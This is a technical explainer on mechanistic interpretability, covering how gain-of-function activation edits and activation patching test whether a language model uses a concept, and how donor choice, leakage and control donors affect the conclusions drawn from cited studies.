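# Gain-of-function activation edits: choosing a replacement activation that isolates one concept

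## What a gain-of-function edit is and what it can show

A gain-of-function edit adds a concept to a neural network's internal state while the network processes an input that lacks it. For example, a researcher might give the network a sentence with a singular subject, overwrite part of its internal state partway through so that it carries the concept "plural", and let the processing finish. If the output then suits a plural subject, this is some evidence that the overwritten part represents grammatical number.

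The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which internal variables of a trained network produce its behaviour. Observation alone cannot identify these variables, because a simple classifier can often read a concept off a network's internal state even when nothing later in the network depends on it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore requires an intervention to change behaviour in a way that fits the hypothesis and that mere disturbance of the network could not explain. Most of the trouble with gain-of-function edits comes from the need to rule out disturbance.

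### Activations, directions and scores

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the network holds a vector of numbers, and that vector is the activation at that place. The running activation at one position, from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the step from one layer to the next in a simplified form:

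h_next = h + Attention(h) + MLP(h)

Attention brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. The formula omits normalisation and other details, but it shows that each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it. Whatever an experimenter writes into h at one layer therefore stays available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

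Zhao defines a feature as a variable that can be extracted from an activation. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction v, a vector with as many entries as the activation h, and its value on a given input is the inner product of v and h (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). Zhao distinguishes features from components, which are the places where computation happens, such as a single neuron or an attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel in a layer). A feature may be spread over many neurons, each of which may also take part in many other features.

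At the last position, the network turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Experimenters usually report the logit difference, which is the score of one answer minus the score of another. After "The key", they might take logit("are") − logit("is"), which is negative when the network scores the singular verb higher. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this measure to the alternatives because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, and because contributions to the residual stream add up roughly linearly in it, which is not true of probabilities. They also point out that it can give a false positive. Before the edit, the network normally gives a high score to the answer the experimenter wants to displace, so an edit that damages the network and flattens all its scores will also move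 the logit difference in the expected direction. Looking at the two logits separately is a quick way to check for this.

### Gain and loss

The term "gain of function" comes from genetics, where Hermann Muller classified mutations by their effect. An amorph has lost the gene's function, a hypomorph retains part of it, and a hypermorph has more of it than normal. An antimorph works against the normal gene, and a neomorph does something the normal gene product never did. *Inborn errors of immunity*, a medical review, groups hypermorphs, antimorphs and neomorphs under gain of function. These effects differ, and Warnecke (2026), in *Actually, what is a gain-of-function mutation?*, argues that the label is rather uninformative about a mutation and often misleading. The neomorph is especially relevant to neural networks, where an edit can also produce a new behaviour by a route that did not exist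 before the edit.

A loss-of-function edit to activations removes a concept or component, and the researcher checks whether a behaviour disappears. A gain-of-function edit writes a concept in, and the researcher checks whether a particular behaviour appears. When a concept has only two values, the distinction depends partly on how the edit is described. For example, writing "plural" into a singular noun also deletes "singular". *The differential view of genotype–phenotype relationships* gives a similar example from biology, where losing hair can also be described as gaining naked skin.

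Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place removals and insertions on one scale. A unit's original value on an input is +1, its value on a partner input of the opposite class is −1, and the midpoint is 0. A true removal stops at 0, where the unit favours neither class. An insertion continues to −1, and strong steering goes past it. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the standard removal methods, which replace the activation with zero or a dataset average, do not reliably reach 0 on this scale, and that where they land varies from prompt to prompt. Some experiments reported as removals have therefore removed too little or inserted a little of the opposite class.

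Few interpretability papers speak of gain and loss of function. Their own names are these:

| Name in the literature | What the experimenter does | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising, sufficiency test | Copies an activation from an input that shows the behaviour into one that does not | Gain |
| Steering | Adds a vector along the concept's direction | Gain |
| Counterfactual or interchange intervention | Sets an activation to its value on another input | Gain or loss, depending on the inputs |
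| Noising, resample ablation, necessity test | Copies an activation from an input without the behaviour into one that shows it | Loss |
| Zero or mean ablation | Overwrites an activation with zeros or with an average | Loss |

The pairing of denoising with sufficiency and noising with necessity is still current; *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, has it in its table of options. Two formulas from *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that controls which language a model writes in, make the contrast exact. With d the direction, scaled to length one, steering is

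h′ = h + α · Δ · d

where Δ is the average distance along d between the source language and the target language, and α sets the strength. Ablation is

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

where μ is a reference activation. The second formula resets the coordinate along d to its value at μ and leaves everything at right angles to d alone. As a control the experimenters added random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, since any push of that size might disturb the output.

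### Why removal misses concepts with a backup

Suppose a later component C acts as an OR gate, responding if either A or B is active. When both are active, removing only one leaves C on, so testing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. But inserting either one into an input that lacks both switches C on. Heimersheim and Nanda use this example to show that removal and insertion are not symmetric.

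Real networks contain such arrangements. The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help to write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the logit difference between the names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Ablating the name movers and these backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Heimersheim and Nanda had not been very worried about backups, reasoning that compensation is usually partial and leaves the original component visible. A change of 0.28 is visible, but anyone who judged the three heads by it alone would rate them as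 minor.

Researchers disagree about why the compensation happens. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active when the primary heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating units were already active and opposing the signal in the intact network, and that removing the signal merely ends that opposition. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models by gradually weakening the main signal. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the amount removed, and 52 of those opposed the signal. They had chosen units whose outputs favour words for truth or falsity, so the proportion is weak evidence about networks in general. On the GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads they could reach also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal. Under either account, the measured effect of a removal understates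 what the removed part was doing.

This problem is familiar in genetics. In the plant *Arabidopsis*, mutations that abolish the gene *TSO1* reduce only the seed set and leave the flowers normal, whereas mutations that change one amino acid in its protein severely deform the flowers. *Recessive Antimorphic Alleles Overcome Functionally Redundant Loci to Reveal TSO1 Function* explains that other genes compensate when *TSO1* is missing, so its role became visible only when a mutation made the protein harmful.

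A removal that does abolish the behaviour is informative, but on its own it doesn't meet the stricter standard neuroscientists use in lesion studies, called a double dissociation. This requires that damage to region A impairs function X but not Y, and that damage to region B impairs Y but not X. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends this standard to interpretability researchers. Without some such contrast, a lost behaviour may only mean that the whole network is working badly.

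### What insertion adds, and how it goes wrong

Insertion largely avoids the backup problem. When several internal features carry the same behaviour, deleting one leaves the rest in place, but adding to one can still bring the behaviour out. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a chat model can take on, relies on steering for this reason.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, ran both tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. For each relation between words, such as hypernymy ("dog" to "animal"), they selected 256 features, inserted them into examples of unrelated word pairs, and deleted them from examples where the relation held. Inserting the hypernymy features raised the share of examples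 classified as hypernymy by 69 percentage points, while deleting them changed the classification in only 35% of cases. Diera and Scherp conclude that the model encodes hypernymy redundantly and hyponymy ("dog" to "beagle") more compactly.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks. The figures for hyponymy, 0.75 and 0.41, differ by the same amount as those for hypernymy. The two relations differ in how far deletion moved the classifier's margin, which was 0.18 standardised units for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy. Diera and Scherp trained that classifier on the activations, and they make no claim about the words the model would go on to produce. The experiment therefore shows that the inserted features are enough for an external classifier, which is a weaker result than showing that they are enough for the model.

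Insertion can also miss real causes. If C needs both A and B (an AND gate), inserting A alone into an input that lacks both has no effect, and a researcher may wrongly dismiss A. For the same reason, "sufficient" always means sufficient given everything else in the recipient's run, including the grammar, the attention patterns and the rest of the sentence.

False successes are the more serious danger. Zhao observes that adding a feature's direction may bypass the upstream computation that normally produces it. The behaviour then appears, even though the network might never produce that feature there by itself, or might not rely on it when it does. The units that Ahmad and colleagues collected show how easily this could happen. All of them write words for truth or falsity, but in the intact network some contributed nothing to the verdict on whether a statement is true, and others opposed it.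 A unit's direct effect on a token's logit is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight for that token, so turning up a unit that favours "true" far enough must raise the logit for "true", whatever the unit normally does. In a steering experiment this would count as a success, and a geneticist might call it a neomorph. The danger grows when the edited activation is unlike anything the network produces on natural text, because there is then little reason to think the response reflects normal operation.

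### What the replacement brings with it

All of these edits have a common form. Write h_recipient for the activation that the recipient input produces, r for the replacement, and E for the rule that combines them. The edited activation is

ĥ = E(h_recipient, r)

If E discards the recipient's activation and keeps the replacement, then ĥ = r. If E adds, then ĥ = h_recipient + αr. Whatever the rule, r comes from another sentence, an average over many sentences, or a learned dictionary. It carries every difference between that source and the recipient, not just the tested concept. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how much a single activation can hold. The activations there reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. An activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps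 the language and the type of fact the same. One from a French sentence about a painter would change nearly everything, so a changed answer would be very hard to interpret.

A toy example illustrates the difficulty, using an activation with only three coordinates: grammatical number (−1 for singular, +1 for plural), animacy (−1 for things, +1 for living beings), and context (whatever the surrounding sentence contributes). The recipient is the word "key". The donor, the input that supplies the replacement, is the word "dogs" in a different sentence.

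| Activation | Number | Animacy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, "key" | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Donor, "dogs" | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Intended result, number alone changed | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Copying the donor's activation over the recipient's changes it by (+2, +2, −1), but the test requires a change of (+2, 0, 0). The difference, (0, +2, −1), is leakage, which is information other than the tested concept that the edit also copied.

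The leakage matters because it may not show in the output. Imagine two networks that choose the verb after this noun. In one, the logit difference between "are" and "is" equals twice the number coordinate. In the other, which learned a spurious correlation from its training text, it equals twice the animacy coordinate. On "key", substituting the donor's activation raises the difference from −2 to +2 in both networks. The experimenter would conclude each time that the network uses number, which is false of the second. The intended edit, (+1, −1, 0.5), would distinguish them because it moves the first network to +2 and leaves the second at −2.

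In the toy case, the intended edit is easy to write down because the columns have headings. Real activations have no such labels. The model in *Steering the Language Axis* has 2,048 values at each position, and none is marked "number" or "animacy". Inspecting neurons one at a time is unlikely to solve this. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review extensive evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated features, and that attention heads do too. A researcher therefore has to estimate from examples where grammatical number is represented, and if most of the plural nouns in those examples name animals, the estimate will also contain some animacy.

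## Copying the activation from another input

The coordinates of a real activation have no labels, so the simplest way to write in a concept is to let the network compute the replacement. The researcher runs the network on a second input, the donor, that has the concept, and copies one of the resulting activations into the run on the original input, the recipient. This is activation patching, the case ĥ = r, in which the donor's activation completely replaces the recipient's at the edited place.

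### The procedure

Suppose the recipient is "The key", the donor is "The keys", and the concept is plural number.

1. Run the network on the donor and save its activation at a chosen layer and position, such as layer 10 at the noun.
2. Run the network on the recipient as far as that layer.
3. Overwrite the recipient's activation at the same layer and position with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. They read the new activation at the noun and the recipient's own activations everywhere else.
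5. Compare the logit difference, logit("are") − logit("is"), with its value in the two unedited runs.

A change of 2 in the logit difference (LD) means little unless one knows how far apart the two prompts were, so researchers usually normalise it:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_recipient) / (LD_donor − LD_recipient)

An effect of 0 means the patch left the output unchanged, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the donor's. If the logit difference is −2 on the recipient, +2 on the donor and +1 after the patch, the effect is 3/4. *reward-lens* uses a similar scale for models that score answers, where 1.0 means patching one component removed the model's whole preference between two answers. The ratio becomes unreliable when the donor and recipient give nearly the same logit difference, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise.

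Repeating the procedure at every layer and position shows where copying changes the answer. It is easy to read too much into effects in the first and last layers. In the first layers, the activation at the noun holds little besides the word itself, so overwriting it is almost the same as editing the text. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) makes this point about early patches at the tokens where two prompts differ. Near the final layer, the activation at the last position largely determines the output, so copying it transfers the donor's answer regardless of which concept produced it.

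### Why the two directions can disagree

Either prompt of a pair can serve as the donor. Denoising adds the behaviour and noising removes it, and the two can identify different components, as in the earlier OR and AND gate examples. Heimersheim and Nanda also use a toy circuit to illustrate where in the network a patch succeeds.

The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". The contrasting prompts consist of random words. Noising finds every part of the circuit, since replacing either word's embedding, the head's output or the neuron's output prevents the answer. Denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output, for example, still leaves "Peace" missing.

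The neuron's copied activation comes from a run in which the head had already computed its output, so the patch also brings in the effect of that output. The patch therefore does not show that the neuron produces the answer alone. A successful denoising patch shows that an activation is enough to pass a result on to later layers, but not that the patched component could have computed the result from the recipient's own input.

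### How the donor fixes the hypothesis

In the toy case, copying the activation from "dogs" into "key" changed animacy and context as well as number. If the donor is instead the recipient's own sentence with "keys" in place of "key", the activation at "keys" is (+1, −1, 0.5), which is the vector the test requires. The last two columns give the logit difference in the two imaginary networks.

| Activation at the noun | Number | Animacy | Context | Network using number | Network using animacy |
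|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "key", unedited | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Copied from "dogs", another sentence | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | +2 | +2 |
| Copied from "keys", same sentence | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | +2 | −2 |

"Key" and "keys" form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in the tested concept and in as little else as possible. Replacing the full activation is safe here because it overwrites everything the two inputs share with equal values, so the researcher doesn't need to know what each coordinate represents. Real pairs also differ in other ways. For example, "keys" is a different word from "key".

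For the same reason, patching can only find components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate components that distinguish the two politicians, but not a component that represents that the answer should be a country, even if it is essential, because it behaves identically on both.

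Small changes to the contrasting prompt change which hypothesis a patch tests. The prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" should end in "Mary". If the contrasting prompt only changes the giver to Mary, the answer becomes "John", and both the name and its position in the list have changed. If the contrasting prompt also swaps the names to "Mary and John", the answer is still "John", but it is now second in the list, as "Mary" was originally. A patch between the original and this prompt tests for the name and not its position. If the giver is instead a third person, Alice, no name occurs twice, and the patch tests for the repetition on which the task depends. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts like these for exploring, and a wide range of prompts for confirming a finished hypothesis.

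### From noise to matched prompts

Modern use of this method began in 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues intervened on activations to study gender bias in GPT-2. That year, Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange interventions, which use an explicit algorithm to predict what the patched network should output. Geiger's *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates the idea with addition. The units digits produce a carry in 17 + 25 = 42 but not in 30 + 47 = 77. If an activation represents only the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the carried ten is removed.

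This is a good design for a gain-of-function test because the predicted answer differs from the original answer to either input. A patch that copied the donor's answer would give 77, and a patch that did nothing would leave 42. But in the plural example, the predicted verb is also the donor's verb, so we can't tell from the output whether the patch copied the concept or the answer.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which uses the same prompt for both runs. It adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important words, so that the network no longer answers correctly, and then restores activations from the clean run one place at a time. The noise may remove anything the words conveyed, so a restored answer does not identify one concept. The result also depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and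 colleagues used, the network can sometimes still answer correctly.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, 2023) compares adding noise to a prompt's token embeddings with replacing words in the prompt with matched alternatives. Zhang and Nanda set the noise at three standard deviations of the token embeddings, and for factual recall they built 145 pairs of prompts with equal length and different answers. Both prompts in a pair are ordinary text, so either can be the donor or the recipient, and the other prompt's answer can serve as the second term in the logit difference. Adding noise doesn't produce an alternative answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to take one from the matched pair. Most of the later work described here takes its main donor from a real prompt and uses random vectors as controls.

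### Donors that should fail

An activation copied from a matched donor input can still change the output because of something other than the tested concept. The usual remedy is to add donors that lack the concept but share something else with the real donor.

| Control donor | What its success would indicate |
|---|---|
| The recipient's own activation | The patching procedure itself changes the output |
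| A random vector, scaled to the same size of change | Any disturbance of that size has the effect |
| An input with the same answer but another computation | The patch carries the answer |
| An input with the recipient's own computation in other words | The patch carries general context |
| A donor shuffled in from another item | The effect does not depend on the matching item |

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how much such controls can alter a conclusion. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by 1.875 nats (units of the natural logarithm), against at most 0.486 for other types of problem. Restoring the leading head's activations at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's state from a prompt that asked for addition into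 a matched prompt that asked for subtraction, which raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209 nats. A donor that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338, so the first increase does not show that the copied state transferred addition.

The control donor involved no addition, so the rise cannot be evidence that the head carries addition. Quirke attributes the rise to broad prompt context, and found no clean transfer of a computation in any of the roughly eight combinations of model and task tested with the full set of controls. Many of these comparisons lack confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.209 and 1.338 may be due to chance, but supporting the original claim would still require the addition donor to do clearly better. The method did transfer known task representations into prompts that left the task open, so it can detect some transferable states.

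Random control vectors should match the real patch in size. *RouteVerify* (2026), a study of how models check steps of reasoning, scales its random vectors to the displacement that the real donor causes at each position and layer, because two patches over the same number of tokens can move the activations by very different amounts. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) compares each real patch with one donor that has the wrong operation, 32 random vectors and four patches that should do nothing. It discards the whole comparison if a control's length differs from the real patch's in even the last stored bit.

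A shuffled donor can mean different things. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), the shuffled donor follows the same rule as the matched donor but has entirely different tokens. The paper credits its proposed circuit only if the matched donor outperforms the shuffled one. But any effect the shuffled donor does have must come from content that does not depend on the particular tokens, which is the evidence one would want for a claim about an abstract rule. The researcher therefore needs to decide beforehand whether the shuffle should preserve the concept.

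Shuffling can also expose a faulty statistic. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) studies how numbers in a prompt affect a model's scores for animals, using patches in both directions between 128 pairs of numbers. The first analysis subtracted the recipient's score and failed its permutation test, because the same recipient term appeared on both sides of the comparison. Two differences that subtract the same quantity can correlate even when the donor is irrelevant. The experimenters switched to a regression that estimates the two influences separately:

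z(patched) = α + β · z(donor) + γ · z(recipient) + ε

Here z is the score for one animal. The further β is above zero with the recipient's score held fixed, the more information the patch carries from the donor. Randomly shuffling the donors should reduce β to about zero.

### A test on recipients where the concept does not apply

Controls can vary the recipient instead of the donor. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied questions with an unstated requirement in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. For example, many models answer "walk" when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, although the car has to be there. For each of 100 scenarios, the donor prompt stated the requirement explicitly. The recipient was either the original question (Active) or a version in which the requirement no longer applied (Removed). They patched the activation at the final token, in the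 layer where a classifier best distinguished Active from Removed prompts. They counted an effect as specific only if it exceeded 1 nat on Active prompts and stayed within 1 nat on Removed prompts.

| Model | Recipient | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Active | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | Removed | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Active | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
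| GPT-OSS-20B | Removed | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

The gap is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the shortcut answer. Qwen3-14B passes the test but GPT-OSS-20B does not, even though the classifier was 88% accurate on its activations. Li and colleagues infer that both models represent the requirement, but that GPT-OSS-20B's representation at this layer does not control its decision.

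The Removed recipients are a valuable control. The final token of a donor prompt may already hold the finished answer, "drive", and copying a finished answer should push both kinds of recipient strongly towards it. The small change on Removed prompts is evidence against this, although it still halves the model's margin, and Li and colleagues do not specify which two answers they compare on these prompts, where the shortcut is correct. They mention a donor-shuffling control but give no result for it. It would have shown whether a stated requirement from an unrelated scenario works equally well, in which case the patch might carry a general instruction to be cautious. They also do not report patches from their prompts with a neutral sentence of matched length, which would have tested the effect of adding a sentence.

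### When a random vector works as well

Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, argues that success with a matched donor is not enough to show which property of the donor was responsible. The experiments use prompts that lead a model to a wrong answer on school mathematics problems, for instance by including a misleading riddle or examples with wrong answers. Tai kept only problems that the model solved without the misleading material and failed with it. The patch replaced one activation, at the first generated token, with the activation from the clean run on the same problem, and the model then wrote out its reasoning as usual.

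Suppose the clean donor rescues 45% of answers in each of two networks, but a random vector also rescues 45% in one network and none in the other. Experiments with clean donors alone produce identical data for both networks at every layer, so no analysis of those data can tell the networks apart. Tai's source-control audit addresses this by using the clean donor to choose a layer, then testing other donors at that layer on new problems. The figures are the percentages of 100 problems rescued, and the last column is in percentage points.

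| Model and misleading material | Clean donor | Random vector | Zeros | Clean run, another layer | Clean minus random (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, riddle | 45 | 42 | 31 | 50 | +3 (−7 to +12) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, riddle | 40 | 42 | 20 | 25 | −2 (−15 to +11) |
| Llama3-8B, wrong examples | 70 | 52 | 52 | 12 | +18 (+8 to +28) |

With the riddles, a random vector of matched spread worked about as well as the activation from the right problem. The recipient's prompt still contains the original problem, so disturbing the first step may be enough to stop the model from following the riddle and let it solve the problem itself. The edit would then restore correct behaviour without transferring any content. With the wrong examples, the clean donor worked better than noise or zeros, but more than half the answers still recovered with either of those replacements.

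Results for donors from other problems are less consistent with this. On an early set of Qwen riddle problems, one fixed activation rescued 55% of answers, compared with 61% for each problem's own clean activation, 39% for a random vector and 16% for zeros. The set had only 31 problems, and Tai had chosen the layer based on the clean donor's success on largely the same problems, which biases the comparison in the clean donor's favor. The larger audit is stronger evidence, but it covers only two models, and two of its three rows use a single random seed. It also uses a lenient threshold. Tai counts a donor's identity as unimportant if its advantage is reliably below 25 percentage points, and the intervals for the riddles still allow a real advantage of 11 or 12 points.

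### Donors from a second model

Sometimes no other prompt produces a suitable activation to copy. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on invented biographies of 2,000 people. For 1,000 of them, two versions of the biography disagreed about the person's university or employer. When a model had learned two universities for one person, the researchers wanted to replace its activation with one that represented only one university. But in that model, any prompt about the same person activates both universities. A prompt about someone else who attended the right university avoids the conflict but also introduces information about that other person.

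Pham and colleagues solve this by taking the donor from a second model, adapting a method that Nikhil Prakash and colleagues published in 2024. This clean model starts from the same pretrained weights and learns the same biographies without the contradictory versions, so the donor and recipient can have identical text. Pham and colleagues copied the outputs of 30 attention heads from the clean model and counted how often the answer flipped to the one the clean model had learned. They also tried conflicts between real facts, for which they could not readily find donors in the same model.

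| Model | Another person, same model | Same person, clean model | Clean model, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.772 | 0.681 | 0.478 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.959 | 0.805 | 0.526 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.611 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.984 | 0.921 | 0.354 |

For the invented people, copying from donor inputs that shared only the answer worked more often than copying from donor inputs that shared the person. The copied head outputs therefore probably carried the name of the university, and little of the success can depend on a memory of the person. This is even more likely because the experimenters had selected heads by their direct contribution to the competing answers.

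Using a second model removes the difference in text but assumes that a given coordinate means the same thing in both models. This is plausible because the models share a starting point, but each was then trained further separately, for 40 passes over the data in the case of GPT-2 XL. Pham and colleagues tested a related concern, that the two models had seen the names of universities and employers with different frequency, and found that a new clean model with matched frequencies gave nearly the same results. That check does not test whether the coordinates still correspond. A more direct check would be to patch between the models for the 1,000 people whose biographies never conflicted, where the answer should stay the same.

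## Telling a concept from the word that carried it

In Pham and colleagues' experiments, the copied head outputs probably carried the name of a university, and the name was enough to change the answer. Changing an answer by copying a name is not enough to support a claim about a concept. The activation at "keys" represents both plural number and token identity, meaning which word or word piece was at that position, and a patch copies both.

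Token identity can affect the result of an edit at either end of the network. A patch in an early layer may do little more than swap one word of the prompt for another. An edit near the output may simply raise the score of the word that names the concept. The network then outputs "France", but the experimenter hasn't learned whether it uses the concept of France for anything.

### Patches that amount to retyping the prompt

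Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the activation at one position after L layers is a sum:

h_L = e(token) + w_1 + w_2 + … + w_L

Here e(token) is the embedding, the fixed vector the network looks up for that token, and w_k is what layer k added (the formula again leaves out details such as position). Before the first layer, the activation is just the embedding. If two prompts differ in one token, copying that token's activation at this point reproduces the donor's run exactly, so the patch adds no information beyond running the two prompts. A few layers later, the embedding still makes up much of the sum, and the main difference between patching and retyping the word is that other positions may already have taken in information from the old word.

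*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, by Han-yu Wang, includes a patch at a word that the donor and recipient prompts share. The recipient prompt redefines a familiar word as its opposite, as in "small means big", and then asks for a synonym of "small". The right answer is "big", but the usual meaning of "small" favours "tiny". The donor prompt replaces both uses of "small" with a neutral word, such as "item". Wang copied activations at three positions: the defined word, "big" in the definition, and the later query word. Of these, only "big" is the same token in both prompts. Recovery is the normalised effect on the logit difference between "big" and "tiny", where 1 matches the neutral prompt.

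| Model | Layer | "big" alone | The two differing words | All three | All three, with "big" from another item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.99 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 15 | −1.99 | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.05 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 3 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.04 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 1.06 | −1.14 |

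Wang chose each layer by how well the three-position patch worked there. Patching the two differing words at the best layer for that patch gave strong recovery near the input, as swapping the words themselves would. Part of the main result may also reflect a word swap, since three of the five chosen layers are also close to the input (layer 2 or 3).

Adding the patch at "big" raised recovery by 0.11 to 0.36. The token there doesn't change, so the gain must come from something that the activation at "big" picked up from its context. Wang then took that one activation from another item, and recovery fell in all 142 cases. This could be because the activation links the defined word to its new meaning, but a simpler explanation is that the swap brought in a wrong answer. Another item usually has another answer, as in "hot means cold", so the swapped activation also brings in the word "cold".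 The scores are consistent with this simpler explanation, since the swap lowered the logit of the right answer by 7.7 to 16.9, whereas the matched patch lowered it by at most 7.0. Wang acknowledges that separating the two explanations would take a donor with the same target word, such as a prompt that defines some other word as "big".

### The same token can belong to a different word

An ambiguous word can supply a donor activation that has the same token but a different meaning. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) patches such a word's activation from one context into another where the word has a different sense, and measures what share of the ten most likely next tokens match the donor's context. For one group of words, the share rose from 0.34–0.41 in early layers to 0.71–0.78 in middle layers and 0.94–0.97 in late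 ones. If the patches had worked by swapping words, they should have been most effective in early layers. The middle layers are the most informative, because an activation close to the output may carry the predicted tokens themselves.

A matching token does not guarantee a matching word, because many words consist of several tokens. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how a network combines these tokens into a word. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as one token, split them artificially, and measured the cosine similarity between the activations of the last piece and the intact word at layer 30 of 32. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

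"Poor" and "error" both end in the token "or". Busigin and Pinter patched activations at that token from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". Patches before layer 1 (counting from 0) had no effect, because the position did not yet hold any information about the word's first token. Copying the attention output of layer 1 closed an average of 53% of the gap across 6,409 such pairs. Checking only that the patched tokens matched would not have revealed that one activation belonged to "poor" and the other to "error".

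For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information from the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. Most of this is specific to assembling words. On a metric suited to both cases, the attention patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary pairs like "the cat" and "a cat".

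The depth this takes varies with the number of pieces in the word and the model's position encoding. In Llama-2-7B, the last position carried enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Among the twelve models tested, those with rotary position encoding, which lets attention use the distance between tokens directly, needed one to five layers, while those with a learned vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. A donor activation taken from an earlier layer may hold only a fragment of the word.

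The score's reference is the network's own activation for the intact word, which includes spelling as well as meaning. A high score shows that the network has assembled the word, but the concept may still be mixed with the word's form. Busigin and Pinter also could not test words that have no single-token version, including many of the names researchers use in patching experiments.

### Writing the activation one position off

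Another way to detect a disguised word swap is to write the donor's activation at the wrong position. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a prompt that declares a new order of the weekdays, such as one beginning "Wednesday, Monday", and asked which day comes after a given day. They replaced the activation at the day named in the question with another day's activation and checked whether the model answered with the inserted day's successor. In the control, they wrote the same activation one token away from the day.

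In about the first 20% of the network's depth, the misplaced activation still changed the answer. The network could apparently use the inserted day from a neighbouring position, much as if someone had typed an extra word into the question. By about 45% of the depth, the activation changed the answer only when inserted at the day's own position. David and Fomin infer that the early activation identifies the day, and that the network only later links that day to a place in the declared order.

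They caution that they ran the control at only two layers where the patch was effective, so they know the change happens between those layers but not exactly where. They have not yet run a full sweep or tested a second model or concept. In their summary across models, however, they report a layer near 0.45 depth in Gemma-12B, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B where the patch succeeds at least 90% of the time and the misplaced version less than 20%. They found no such layer in the models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In those models, the patch worked only in early layers, where a word swap would also work.

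The control tests only whether the effect depends on where the researcher writes the activation. If writing it at the wrong position doesn't produce the effect, then position matters. But the activation at the right position could still carry the word "Wednesday" along with any concept of the day, so passing the control doesn't show that the concept, rather than the word, produces the effect.

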